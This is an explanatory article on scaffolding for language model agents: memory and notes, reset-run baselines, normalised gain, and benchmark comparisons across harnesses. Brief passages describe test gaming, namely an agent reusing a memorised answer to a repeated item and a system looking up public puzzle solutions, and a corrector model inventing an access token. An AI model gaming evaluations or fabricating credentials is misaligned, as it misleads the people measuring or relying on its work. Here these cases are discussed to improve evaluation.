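# Simple scaffolding for language models: summaries, notes and prompt optimisation

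## What a simple scaffold is

A scaffold is the code and saved text around a language model that determine what the model reads, what it can do and what remains after it stops. The model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns one piece of text into another. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a search or keep a record of earlier work. Ordinary software adds these abilities through a loop that calls the model repeatedly, code that carries out the commands in its output, and a few text files. Engineers call a model inside such a loop an agent.

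Scaffolds range from a page of code to large packaged products, usually called harnesses. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka describes Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, as application layers around a language model. Weng (2026) explains in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that a full harness also handles permissions, evaluation and the design of whole workflows. A simple scaffold has little more than the loop, a way to shorten the history, notes, and instructions that someone can improve between runs. Much recent engineering has gone into this outer layer. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that developers now build agents "less by changing model weights than by reorganizing the runtime around them".

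### What one call does

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training determines these numbers, and using the model does not change them. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which presents an early system for managing a chatbot's memory, describes the simplest form of a call to the model. The scaffold joins everything the model should read into a single string, the model returns another string, and the scaffold checks that output for a command to execute. The model also computes intermediate values, but *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these typically disappear when the request ends. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software sends the earlier messages again with each new one.

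A scaffold can send a model only as much text as fits in the model's context window, which is the number of tokens it can handle in one call. Tokens are chunks of a few characters each, and Packer and colleagues estimate that a 250-character message takes 50 of them. By their count, context windows in January 2024 ranged from 2,000 tokens for the first Llama model to 200,000 for Yi-34B-200k. GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens at its release, enough for about 140 chat messages.

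Larger windows reduce the problem but don't remove it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which models recall information in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic reports the effect in all models, though it is milder in some. Part of the explanation is the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the pairs by 10,000. A scaffold that selects what goes into the window can therefore help even when everything would fit.

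An instance is one fresh start of the model on one task, carrying over only the text that the scaffold supplies. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that works on the same program all week. Every Monday it rediscovers the directory layout and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

### The loop and the four places to intervene

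Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", LLM being short for large language model. A tool is any command that the scaffold offers, such as a web search or a database query. The whole arrangement fits into about ten lines:

```
prompt  = read("standing_prompt.txt")               # standing prompt
notes   = read("notes.txt")                         # notes
history = [task]                                    # running history
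for step in range(max_steps):                       # loop
    output  = model(prompt + notes + history)       # text in, text out
    result  = run(output)                           # loop
    history = shorten(history + [output, result])   # running history
    notes   = revise(notes, output, result)         # notes
    if is_final(output): break                      # loop
write("notes.txt", notes)                           # notes
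write("standing_prompt.txt", improve(prompt, history, result))
```

The comments mark the four places where a designer can change the agent's behaviour without changing the model. In the loop, the designer decides which tools exist, what happens after an error and when to stop. The running history is the growing list of outputs and results, and `shorten` controls how much of it stays in the model's input. The notes are text that the agent writes to use later. The standing prompt holds the instructions that every instance receives before its task.

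Each of the functions `shorten`, `revise` and `improve` can be a line of ordinary code, such as one that drops every result older than ten steps. It can also be another call to the same model, such as a request to summarise the history so far. If all three return their input unchanged and the notes file is empty, the scaffold is essentially the loop in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In that loop, the agent alternates written reasoning with actions, and each new observation is added to the history.

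Real systems lay out the model's input in much the same way. MemGPT, for example, divides it into fixed instructions, a block of working notes that the model can edit through commands, and a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of those that have dropped out. The model has no access to anything outside these sections during a call until a command brings it back in.

### An example: an unfamiliar database

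*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for whether agents improve with experience. One of them suits all four places. An agent must answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews without being told how the database is organised. The ten tables have obscure names, and their conventions differ between product groups. For example, electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices for office products and musical instruments are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

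(Asawa and colleagues call the whole series a task and each question an instance. Here each question counts as a task of its own, and a new instance of the model takes it up.)

The loop alone is enough to answer question 8, which is how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. The model writes a query, and the scaffold runs it and returns the rows or an error message. After two or three attempts, the agent has found that the code for electronics is `g2`, that the reviews are in `g2_reviews`, and that the `vrf` column is 1 for a verified purchase.

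Those printouts pile up in the running history. Over 40 questions, the agent may run up to 600 exploratory queries. A scaffold can keep all the results in one long conversation, which is the simplest memory that Asawa and colleagues test. It can also cut old printouts once the agent has used them, or clear the history after each question, so that the agent starts the next one with no earlier results.

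A few lines of notes would bridge that gap: electronics is `g2`, `vrf` marks verified purchases, and the price column `prc` is in cents for electronics only. An agent that has the facts about `g2` and `vrf` needs only one query to answer question 8, which raises its score from 0.80 or 0.87 to 0.93 under the scoring rule. The line about cents can raise the score far more, because an agent that mistakes cents for dollars gives an answer a hundred times too large and scores zero, however few queries it used.

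The standing prompt is for advice that would help with any database, such as checking the units of a price column before adding it up. After question 20, the benchmark puts updated electronics prices in a new column, `prc_v2`, but leaves the old `prc` column in place. An agent that follows its earlier notes gets outdated prices and no error message. Unlike those notes, the general advice to check a remembered column before relying on it would still apply after the change.

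### Memory as a state

The same arrangement has a compact mathematical form. Du writes it as two rules, one for choosing an action and one for updating the memory:

```
a_t     = π_θ( x_t, R(m_t, x_t), g_t )
m_{t+1} = U( m_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t )
```

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x* (a question, or the rows from its last query) and has a memory *m*. The function *R* selects the part of the memory given to the model, and *g* is the current goal. The policy π, a model with weights θ, produces the action *a*. The environment then returns feedback *o* and perhaps a score *r*, and the update rule *U* combines the old memory with this experience to produce the next memory.

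Most designs in this field are choices of *R* and *U*. In ReAct, the memory is a list of every observation and action, *U* appends to it, and *R* returns all of it. In a summarising scaffold, *U* shortens the memory. In a searchable archive, *U* keeps everything and *R* selects what to return. If the scaffold empties *m* before each task, the agent becomes what Asawa and colleagues call stateless. Its behaviour then depends only on the current task, so it cannot improve from one task to the next. The stateless version is the baseline for measuring what memory carried between tasks adds to the same agent.

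Du also connects the two rules to the partially observable Markov decision process, an older framework for decisions under incomplete information. In this framework, an agent cannot see the true state of the world, so it acts on a belief state, a summary of its history. Ideally the summary is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the agent can choose as well from it as from the whole history. A few lines about table names come close to that for the database, except when a question depends on a column they leave out.

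The rules also show how a mistake can spread, since the agent's actions determine what enters the memory and the memory shapes its later actions. Du writes that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

### Text or weights, one task or many

In these rules, an agent can improve through changes to either θ or *m*. Training adjusts the weights, θ, over many examples so that good outputs become more likely. A scaffold leaves θ unchanged and changes the text. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) made this distinction explicit by defining the policy as the model's parameters together with the contents of its memory. Their agent writes comments on its own failures and reads them before it tries again. They list as advantages that the method needs no further training and that people can read what the agent has learned. They concede that it depends on the model's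 ability to judge its own work and isn't guaranteed to succeed.

Huang and colleagues point out that text outside the model is easy to add, replace or delete, and can preserve a fact in its original form. But the agent has to look it up, which takes time, and a poor search returns irrelevant notes that interfere with the task. Knowledge in the weights needs no lookup, but changing the weights is expensive and can overwrite or distort what the model had learned before. Someone who rents a model through a company's interface may not have a choice between the two, since the text is often the only part they can change.

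Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* makes the usual distinction between short-term memory, which stays in the context window during a single run, and long-term memory, which is stored outside the window and brought back when relevant. The running history is normally short-term and the standing prompt long-term. Notes can be either, since a to-do list is useful only until the task is finished, but a note on what `vrf` means is useful for as long as the database keeps that column.

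"Across tasks" can also mean two different things. Reflexion carries its comments from one attempt to the next attempt at the same problem. The database agent has to apply what it found on one question to a different question, which is harder because it has to write its notes before it can tell which facts later questions will need.

### Origins

Neural networks with built-in memory date from about 2014, but they learned through training how to use it. The text-based designs appeared within about a year of one another. In October 2022 Yao and colleagues published ReAct, which runs a model with frozen weights in a loop of reasoning, action and observation. In March 2023 Shinn and colleagues added written lessons from failed attempts. In April *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gave 25 characters in a simulated town a full written record of their experiences, from which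 the software retrieved entries and drew broader reflections. In May *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Minecraft agent that saved its working programs in a library and reused them in new worlds. In October MemGPT, modelled on a computer's operating system, let the model itself move text between its context window and outside storage.

Voyager's best-known result, a 15.3-fold gain in speed, comes from Wang and colleagues' comparison with AutoGPT, a rival agent. Voyager took 6 rounds of prompting on average to reach wooden tools, and AutoGPT took 92. Du credits the skill library with the gain, but Voyager took only 7 rounds without it. The library made more difference when the researchers moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory. Voyager then needed 18 to 21 rounds on each of four unfamiliar tasks, compared with 26 to 36 without the library, and one of the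 twelve attempts without it failed.

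## How to measure what a scaffold adds

An agent that keeps notes and does better on its fortieth task than on its first may have learned, or the later tasks may have been easier. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran an agent with no memory through standard web-browsing tests in their usual order. In two of the three task series they plotted, its success rate began at about 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. This agent carries nothing from one task to the next, so its success rate fell because the later tasks were harder. An agent that learned steadily could still have a falling success rate on the same series.

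A high score may also come from the model rather than the scaffold. WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 46.7% of 684 of these tasks without memory and 53.9% with ReasoningBank, a method that stores written lessons. Ye and colleagues reached 55.3% with the newer GPT-5-mini and no memory. A third explanation is extra computation, since a scaffold that writes and rereads notes usually uses more tokens per task.

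### The reset run

To deal with the first two problems, researchers run the same system twice on the same tasks, once with its memory and once in the stateless version described earlier, called the reset run. For the ten-line program in the previous section, the reset run means restoring `notes.txt` and `standing_prompt.txt` to their original contents before every task. Both runs face equally hard questions, so subtracting the reset run's score from the other score leaves the effect of what the agent carried over.

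The difference, or gain, needs a common scale before anyone can average it over tasks. In Continual Learning Bench, a database question scores between 0 and 1, while a poker hand scores in multiples of the minimum bet. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room left for improvement, a measure with a precedent in education research:

```
normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)
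```

Here "stateful" is the average score with memory and "stateless" is the average score in the reset run. If memory raises the score from 0.40 to 0.55 and the maximum is 1.0, the normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is also 0.15 points, but its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%.

The result depends on how the maximum is set. For poker, Asawa and colleagues set it by simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards. For the database, they use 1.0, the score for answering all 40 questions correctly without any exploratory queries. An agent that starts with an empty memory could only do that by guessing, so even perfect learning would stay below 100%.

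Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, use a ceiling that allows for the cost of learning. Their tasks are puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The agent sees an input grid and has to produce the output. It can buy worked examples of the rule or submit guesses. Each example and each wrong guess costs 1 unit from a budget of 16, and failing the puzzle costs all 16. The main series has 25 rules, and each rule comes up eight times with a new grid. The share learned is:

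```
L = (U0 − U) / (U0 − U*)
```

*U* is the average share of the budget that the agent spends with memory, so lower is better, and *U0* is the same average for the reset run. *U\** is the average for an agent with perfect memory, which spends as much as the reset run the first time it meets a rule and nothing afterwards. Suppose the reset run spends 40% of the budget on every puzzle. An agent with perfect memory spends that much on one visit in eight, so its average is 5%. An agent that averages 30% with memory then has L = (40 − 30) / (40 − 5), or 0.29. An agent that retains nothing useful scores about 0, and one whose memory makes it worse scores below 0.

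After the series, Lenton and colleagues freeze the memory and give the agent two tests. One measures memorisation with new grids for the 25 known rules, and the other measures generalisation with 100 unfamiliar puzzles. They score both tests by the share saved, (U0 − U) / U0. Both ratios can make a small change look big. For example, an agent that cuts its use of the budget from 2% to 1% has saved half, but only one percentage point.

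Differences in grid difficulty can distort a comparison between an agent's first visit to a rule and its later ones, although this comparison needs no reset run. Lenton and colleagues tried it on an agent with no memory, which should show no change. The agent spent 3 to 16 percentage points more on the later visits, depending on the model, because the later grids happened to be harder. The comparison also favours an agent that starts badly.

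### When the scaffold lowers the reset run

Both formulas measure improvement over the reset run, but a bad scaffold can make that run score lower than the model would in a basic loop. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved 31 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in Lenton and colleagues' basic loop, but only 18 in prime-agent, a packaged harness, with its memory wiped. If memory had then raised the score to 31, the measured gain would have been large, although the user would have been no better off than with the basic loop. Lenton and colleagues therefore also run the bare model when they verify outside submissions, and flag any system whose reset run does worse.

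In Asawa and colleagues' epidemiology task, agents estimate survival for groups of patients, and a score of zero is no better than giving every group the study's overall average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of twelve systems, +0.795, but the lowest total score, −0.784. Its reset run, without memory, therefore scored about −1.58 (the total score minus the gain). The same model with its full history in context scored +0.762, and its reset run scored about +0.58. The notepad's gain was mostly a partial recovery from a very poor reset score. Some of the difference between the two reset runs may be chance, since Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with memory but only once without.

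Comparing final scores can also mislead. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues compared their IBM memory system with ACE, the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which keeps a growing list of short lessons. They used AppWorld, a test where agents write code to operate simulated email, shopping and payment apps. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the IBM system completed 89.3% of tasks and ACE 80.4%. But the two agents used different prompt templates, and without memory they scored 79.8% and 72.0%. Memory therefore added 9.5 and 8.4 points, so most of the IBM system's nine-point lead came from the rest of the scaffold. To judge a memory system, a reader needs scores for the plain loop, the reset run and the run with memory.

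### Cheap baselines

A positive gain shows that carrying information over helped, but not that an elaborate memory system was necessary. Several simpler alternatives are worth trying first.

The simplest baseline keeps the full history in context, like the single long conversation in the database example, and loses text only when the window fills up. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, it beat most of the dedicated memory systems. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar environments, has a similar baseline that adds the complete histories of earlier episodes to each new prompt. A second baseline keeps the model the same but discards everything after each episode, so a new method can be compared with both extremes.

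Replaying stored examples is almost as simple. In Continual-ARC, a short program stores every worked example that the agent buys and shows it again for free when the same rule returns. It never tries to state the rule. On new grids for known rules, it still cut spending by 37% compared with the reset run with Qwen3.5-9B, and by 44% with a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash. Most of the harnesses that Lenton and colleagues tested saved less.

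Methods such as ACE condense the logs of earlier tasks into lessons. Comparing these lessons with the unedited logs shows whether the rewriting adds anything. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on AppWorld with Qwen3.5-27B. The agent completed 66% of tasks without memory, 73% with all the logs in context, and between 65% and 68% with three lesson-writing methods that worked without correct answers. In this test, the logs improved performance, but most of that improvement was lost when they were rewritten as lessons.

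Adding any text to a prompt can change how a model behaves, regardless of the text's content. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) therefore includes a fixed note as a kind of placebo. The note contains no procedure and begins "You can call the functions provided in this conversation." If lessons do no better than this note, their content has added nothing. The size of a gain also doesn't show what caused it. *PAST-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants with memory on and off, found that agents with the same overall gain differed markedly in how much evidence there was that they had used their memory as intended.

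### Unequal compute

The reset run doesn't correct for the tokens that a memory system spends on writing, searching and rereading its notes. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested what a plain agent could do with a similar budget. On four WebArena sites, they gave three memory or skill methods up to 10 steps per task and the plain agent up to 15. The table compares the plain agent with the most successful of the three methods, which saves reusable Python functions. Each figure is an average over three runs.

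| Model | Plain agent: success | Plain agent: tokens per task | Best memory or skill method: success | Best memory or skill method: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 73,600 | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% | 90,200 | 29.0% | 99,800 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% | 95,500 | 40.2% | 125,800 |

The match is only approximate, because nobody can fix in advance how many tokens an agent will use on a website. With GPT-5.4-mini, the other two methods used slightly fewer tokens than the plain agent. The plain agent also read web pages with duplicated text removed, a small advantage unrelated to memory. Even so, the result is a serious problem for studies that count only the tokens spent on acting.

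Extra tokens don't explain every gain, though. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), working memory raised success on simulated customer-service tasks from 58.1% to 82.0% with about 25% more tokens per task. Tokens per solved task fell from about 116,000 to 102,000. A version that kept its whole library of skills in the prompt used even more tokens but solved only 65.6% of tasks.

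Methods with equal token budgets can still differ in the other resources they use. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) compares memory methods at 6 million tokens each, but that total excludes training done beforehand and the time each run takes. Lenton and colleagues record computation but leave it out of the score, because they know of no fair way to convert between prompt tokens and changes to a model's weights.

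### Correct answers in the notes

Some methods use the correct answers to write their notes, but a deployed agent may never get those answers. In one financial test in *Agentic Context Engineering*, DeepSeek-V3.1 labels terms in company filings and updates its notes after each question. The paper's method, ACE, raised accuracy by 6.0 points when it had the correct answers and lowered it by 3.4 points when it did not. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier note-keeping method, raised accuracy by 3.5 points with the answers and lowered it by 2.4 points without them.

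How much an agent benefits from seeing correct answers depends on what other feedback it gets. On AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code works, ACE gained 17.0 points when it built its notes with answers and 14.8 without them. On a test of financial calculations, it did slightly better without answers than with them. A comparison between methods is hard to interpret unless they all have the same access to answers.

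*EvoWeave* (2026) sets out a strict version of this rule. The official evaluator runs only after an attempt ends, and none of its output reaches any method's memory. The agent attempts each task once. Every method starts with an empty memory and takes the tasks in the same order.

### Too few runs

Language models produce varied output, and memory can increase the variation because a chance event early on can affect later notes. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 percentage points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. Across two memory methods and twelve groups of tasks, the spread grew in 17 of 24 cases.

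ReasoningBank's average gain on WebArena was 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the gain became a loss of 4.5 points. The usual order starts with easier tasks, which seems to help the agent write useful notes early. A reset run cannot reveal this effect because task order doesn't affect an agent without memory, so measuring it requires repeating the run with memory in several orders.

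Two runs can have nearly the same average score but succeed on different tasks. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated runs with identical settings on 168 AppWorld tasks, about 32 tasks changed between success and failure, while the total barely changed. They now treat differences of fewer than about five tasks, or 3 percentage points, as noise. Choosing the best of several settings by their scores on the test tasks can also overstate the gain. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the best of four settings gained 15.5 points, while the rule they had fixed in advance, to include every lesson, gained 11.3.

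The reset run needs the same care. Partway through Lenton and colleagues' experiments, a provider changed how it served GLM-5.3 Flash. A harness with expert instructions appeared to save 10% on unfamiliar puzzles when compared with the old reset run, but the saving was 1% when compared with reset runs from the same weeks as the runs with memory.

### Test items that return unchanged

If question 8 of the database test came up twice, an agent could write down the answer, "18,743", and reuse it without running a query. Its score would rise, but it would have learned nothing about the database that could help with question 9. *SEA-Eval* (2026) separates memorisation from learning that transfers by mixing exact repeats of a task with versions that need the same steps but have different details. An agent that becomes more efficient only on the exact repeats has memorised a solution to one specific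 task.

Continual-ARC avoids exact repeats by generating a new grid for each visit. However, the rules and the programs that solve them are public, so a system could look up the right program by a puzzle's name and solve every puzzle without learning anything. Lenton and colleagues therefore rename the puzzles in each run and check outside submissions on 50 unpublished rules.

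## From a single answer to a loop with tools

A model that answers in a single call cannot test its answer. This is a serious handicap in programming, as the benchmark SWE-bench illustrates. Each of its tasks is a real problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the agent must write a patch that fixes the problem. The evaluators then run tests on the patched program. In a single call, the model reads the report and some of the program's files and writes the whole patch. If it gets the name of one function wrong, the patch fails and the model never sees the error.

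In a loop with tools, the model can run the faulty program, read the error message, open the file where the crash happened, change a line and run the program again. Each result can give it information that was in neither the prompt nor its weights. Extra reasoning is not a reliable substitute for this information. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback sometimes did worse.

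The SWE-bench team (2025) recalled that the highest score was just a couple of percent when they created the benchmark in 2023. Half a year later, their agent, SWE-agent, solved up to 20% of the tasks with the models of early 2024. The loop was not the only reason for the improvement, because SWE-agent also had special tools and interfaces. Much of the work on these went into compensating for the models' odd habits, such as retrying a failed command unchanged.

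### A coding agent in about 100 lines

The same team later asked how much of this machinery was still necessary, and built mini-SWE-agent. Its core is a Python class of about 100 lines, and its only tool is bash, a standard command line. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes the loop, which handles a SWE-bench task as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the problem report.
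2. The model replies with a bash command, such as a search for the function that crashed.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the reply and runs it in a container, an isolated copy of the program and its surroundings.
4. The scaffold adds the output, including any error message, to the history and calls the model again.
5. When the agent has finished, the loop stops and the evaluators test the patch.

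The model has to search and edit files with ordinary commands such as `grep` and `sed`. Version 1 of the scaffold extracts each command from the model's text, while version 2 uses the tool-call format that models learn in training. SWE-bench warns that scores from the two versions may not be comparable, so design choices could affect the result even in a scaffold this small.

When the SWE-agent team launched the program in 2025, it solved 65% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had checked. It used Claude Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic had reported 70% with its own unpublished scaffold. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives much higher scores for newer models in the same kind of loop. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens and cost $1.29 per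 task. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores leave so little room for improvement.

The weakest model on the list, Command A, solved 7.8% in this loop. Nearly the whole scale therefore separates the best model from the worst with the scaffold held constant. For two models, Vals AI also lists scores in packaged harnesses:

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
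|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

The small loop, mini-SWE-agent, did better each time, solving 14 more of the 500 tasks with Opus 4.8 and about 31 more with GPT 5.5. It also cost two to three times as much as Claude Code and Codex, so it may have done better by working longer on each task. That explanation fits the comparison with Factory less well, since Factory took almost as long as mini-SWE-agent.

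### The same model in different scaffolds

Other comparisons show much larger effects, and some favour the more elaborate scaffold. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for agents that work in a command line. Its leaderboard ranks pairs of a scaffold and a model, so one model can appear several times. Rudraraju's *Your Coding Agent Has Amnesia* collects six entries for GPT-5.3-Codex. Their scores range from 64.7% with Terminus 2, the benchmark's own reference scaffold, to 78.4% with SageAgent.

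The listed margins of error are between 2.0 and 2.7 points, so a gap of 13.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of that gap is between Terminus 2 and the other five scaffolds. Those five all scored between 74.6% and 78.4%, close enough that their order could be due to chance. OpenAI's entry, Simple Codex, is in the middle of this group at 75.1%.

A leaderboard also compares finished products that differ in many ways at once. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, kept GPT-5.2-Codex as the model and changed the prompt, the tools and the code that runs between steps. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. According to Rudraraju, one change gave the model more reasoning time for planning and checking, so extra computation may account for part of the rise.

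In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collect many such cases and argue that a benchmark score means little without a description of the harness. They claim that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. To test this, they ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

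Their minimal harness keeps the whole history, describes every tool at length and doesn't retry a tool that fails. The improved harness summarises older steps, shortens the tool descriptions, retries failed tools and returns errors in a clearer format. The full harness also makes the agent check its work at each step and can return it to an earlier state. The last column of the table adds Vals AI's scores for the same models in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks.

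| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | mini-SWE-agent (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 76.2% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. Measured as variance, the harness effect was 7.8 times the model effect. The gains didn't depend on using more tokens overall. The three models together used 109 million tokens in the minimal harness, 70 million in the improved one and 82 million in the full one. The logs show that agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information or broke something else, which may explain their lower scores. The checks in the full harness, which caught failed edits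 and tests that had not run, may also have helped.

The ratio of 7.8 is weaker evidence about scaffolds in general than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues chose three models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, which made a small model effect likely. They also compare two models in two harnesses nine times, and report that the two models change order in six of these comparisons. Three equally good models would produce four or five changes by chance, and three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

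A bigger difficulty is that all three models scored 11 to 16 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in the full harness, as the last column of the table shows. The conditions were not equal, since Zhang and colleagues limited each agent to 50 steps and each output to 4,096 tokens, while Vals AI ran GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting. Still, a simple loop can evidently do better than the minimal harness did, and some of the measured gain came from repairing that harness's weaknesses.

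*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions that require web research, files and code. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, one wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one had separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software defect, and 14 points higher when those attempts counted as wrong. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. But the ReAct loop had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of planning.

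### Changing one part at a time

To find out which part of a scaffold helps, researchers have to replace one component and keep the others the same. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for this that divides an agent into perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action. The formats for what passes between these components are fixed, so any memory module works with any reasoning module.

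Their main test is DeliveryBench, in which the agent works as a courier in a simulated city and is scored on its hourly profit. With GPT-5 mini and a ReAct loop, profit was 8.54 with a basic memory that mostly returned raw observations. It rose to 30.67 with MemoryBank, which combines raw records, summaries and more general insights. An agent that planned first and then acted improved from 6.18 to 26.78 with the same change. When the agent used plain step-by-step reasoning, the gains from better memory were smaller and less consistent.

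The advantage also depended on the task. In MiniGrid, a set of short puzzles on a grid, reasoning modules often did as well as anything else, and memory was less consistently useful. In longer tasks, agents often lost track of what they had already done. One household agent that had to move pillows put the first in place, mistook it for the next one, and kept picking it up and putting it down. Reflection, in which the model reviews an action before carrying it out, helped most when the combination of reasoning and memory was weak.

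An added component can also make a trained agent worse. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the courier task with standard reinforcement learning. In a ReAct loop, the trained model earned 5.62 with basic memory but 4.03 with MemoryBank. A version trained with summaries of its own history improved from 5.83 to 7.07 with MemoryBank. The first version probably did worse because it had learned to act on inputs in one format and then received them in another.

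McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, tested a scaffold for Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a single consumer graphics card. On AppWorld, the test with simulated apps, the model solved 5.4% of 168 tasks without the new scaffold. This "unaided" model already ran in a ReAct-style loop, so the study measures what two further roles add to a loop. The same model fills all three roles:

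- The main agent writes the code for the next step.
- The summariser shortens the history once it passes a limit, but copies passwords, access tokens and earlier results word for word. (The next section deals with summaries of this kind.)
- The corrector checks the proposed code against the documentation of the apps. It doesn't see the conversation, so it can't repeat the main agent's earlier misunderstandings.

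With all three roles, the model solved 15 tasks (8.9%), up from 9. All six extra successes were among the easiest tasks. McClendon and colleagues measured the corrector's separate effect only on a compressed version of the model, which has lower numerical precision but room for a longer context. That version solved 5 tasks in the plain loop, 8 with the corrector and 10 with both extra roles. The number of tasks that failed because of wrong arguments in calls to the apps, which the documentation can reveal, fell from 29 to 15. Planning failures rose from 43 to 54, partly because agents that avoided wrong arguments could still fail later.

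On the hardest tasks, the corrector sometimes invented an access token because its isolation kept it from seeing the real one. The compressed model solved one of these tasks in the plain loop and none with the corrector.

These numbers are very small, and the 95% intervals for the main result overlap (2.8% to 9.9% without the extra roles and 5.5% to 14.2% with them). With the extra roles, each step could also take three calls to the model instead of one. The baseline is also doubtful, because McClendon and colleagues cite another study in which Qwen3-8B, without memory, averaged 15.0% over four attempts at AppWorld. They attribute the difference to the repeated attempts, but repetition raises the chance of at least one success, not the average success rate. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the 12,000-token context window, must have caused the difference, and it had a larger effect than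 the added roles.

Rodionov changed even less. He put a small control program around Codex and told Codex to stop and report when it was in difficulty. The control program then restarted the same conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice on the task. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, the average score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points in four combinations of model and reasoning effort, but costs rose too. Scores also rose in seven of eight comparisons on mazes, while changes on Terminal-Bench were small and went in both directions.

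A second change made the control program reset automatically after a lost game. The agent's instructions already described when to reset, so the change added no new knowledge, but it alone closed between 34% and 60% of the gap to an agent with a scaffold made for these games. It helped because ordinary code follows a rule more reliably than a model working from instructions.

### Comparisons that found little difference

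METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. Many readers suspected that METR was underestimating models because it used generic scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore compared these scaffolds with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models.

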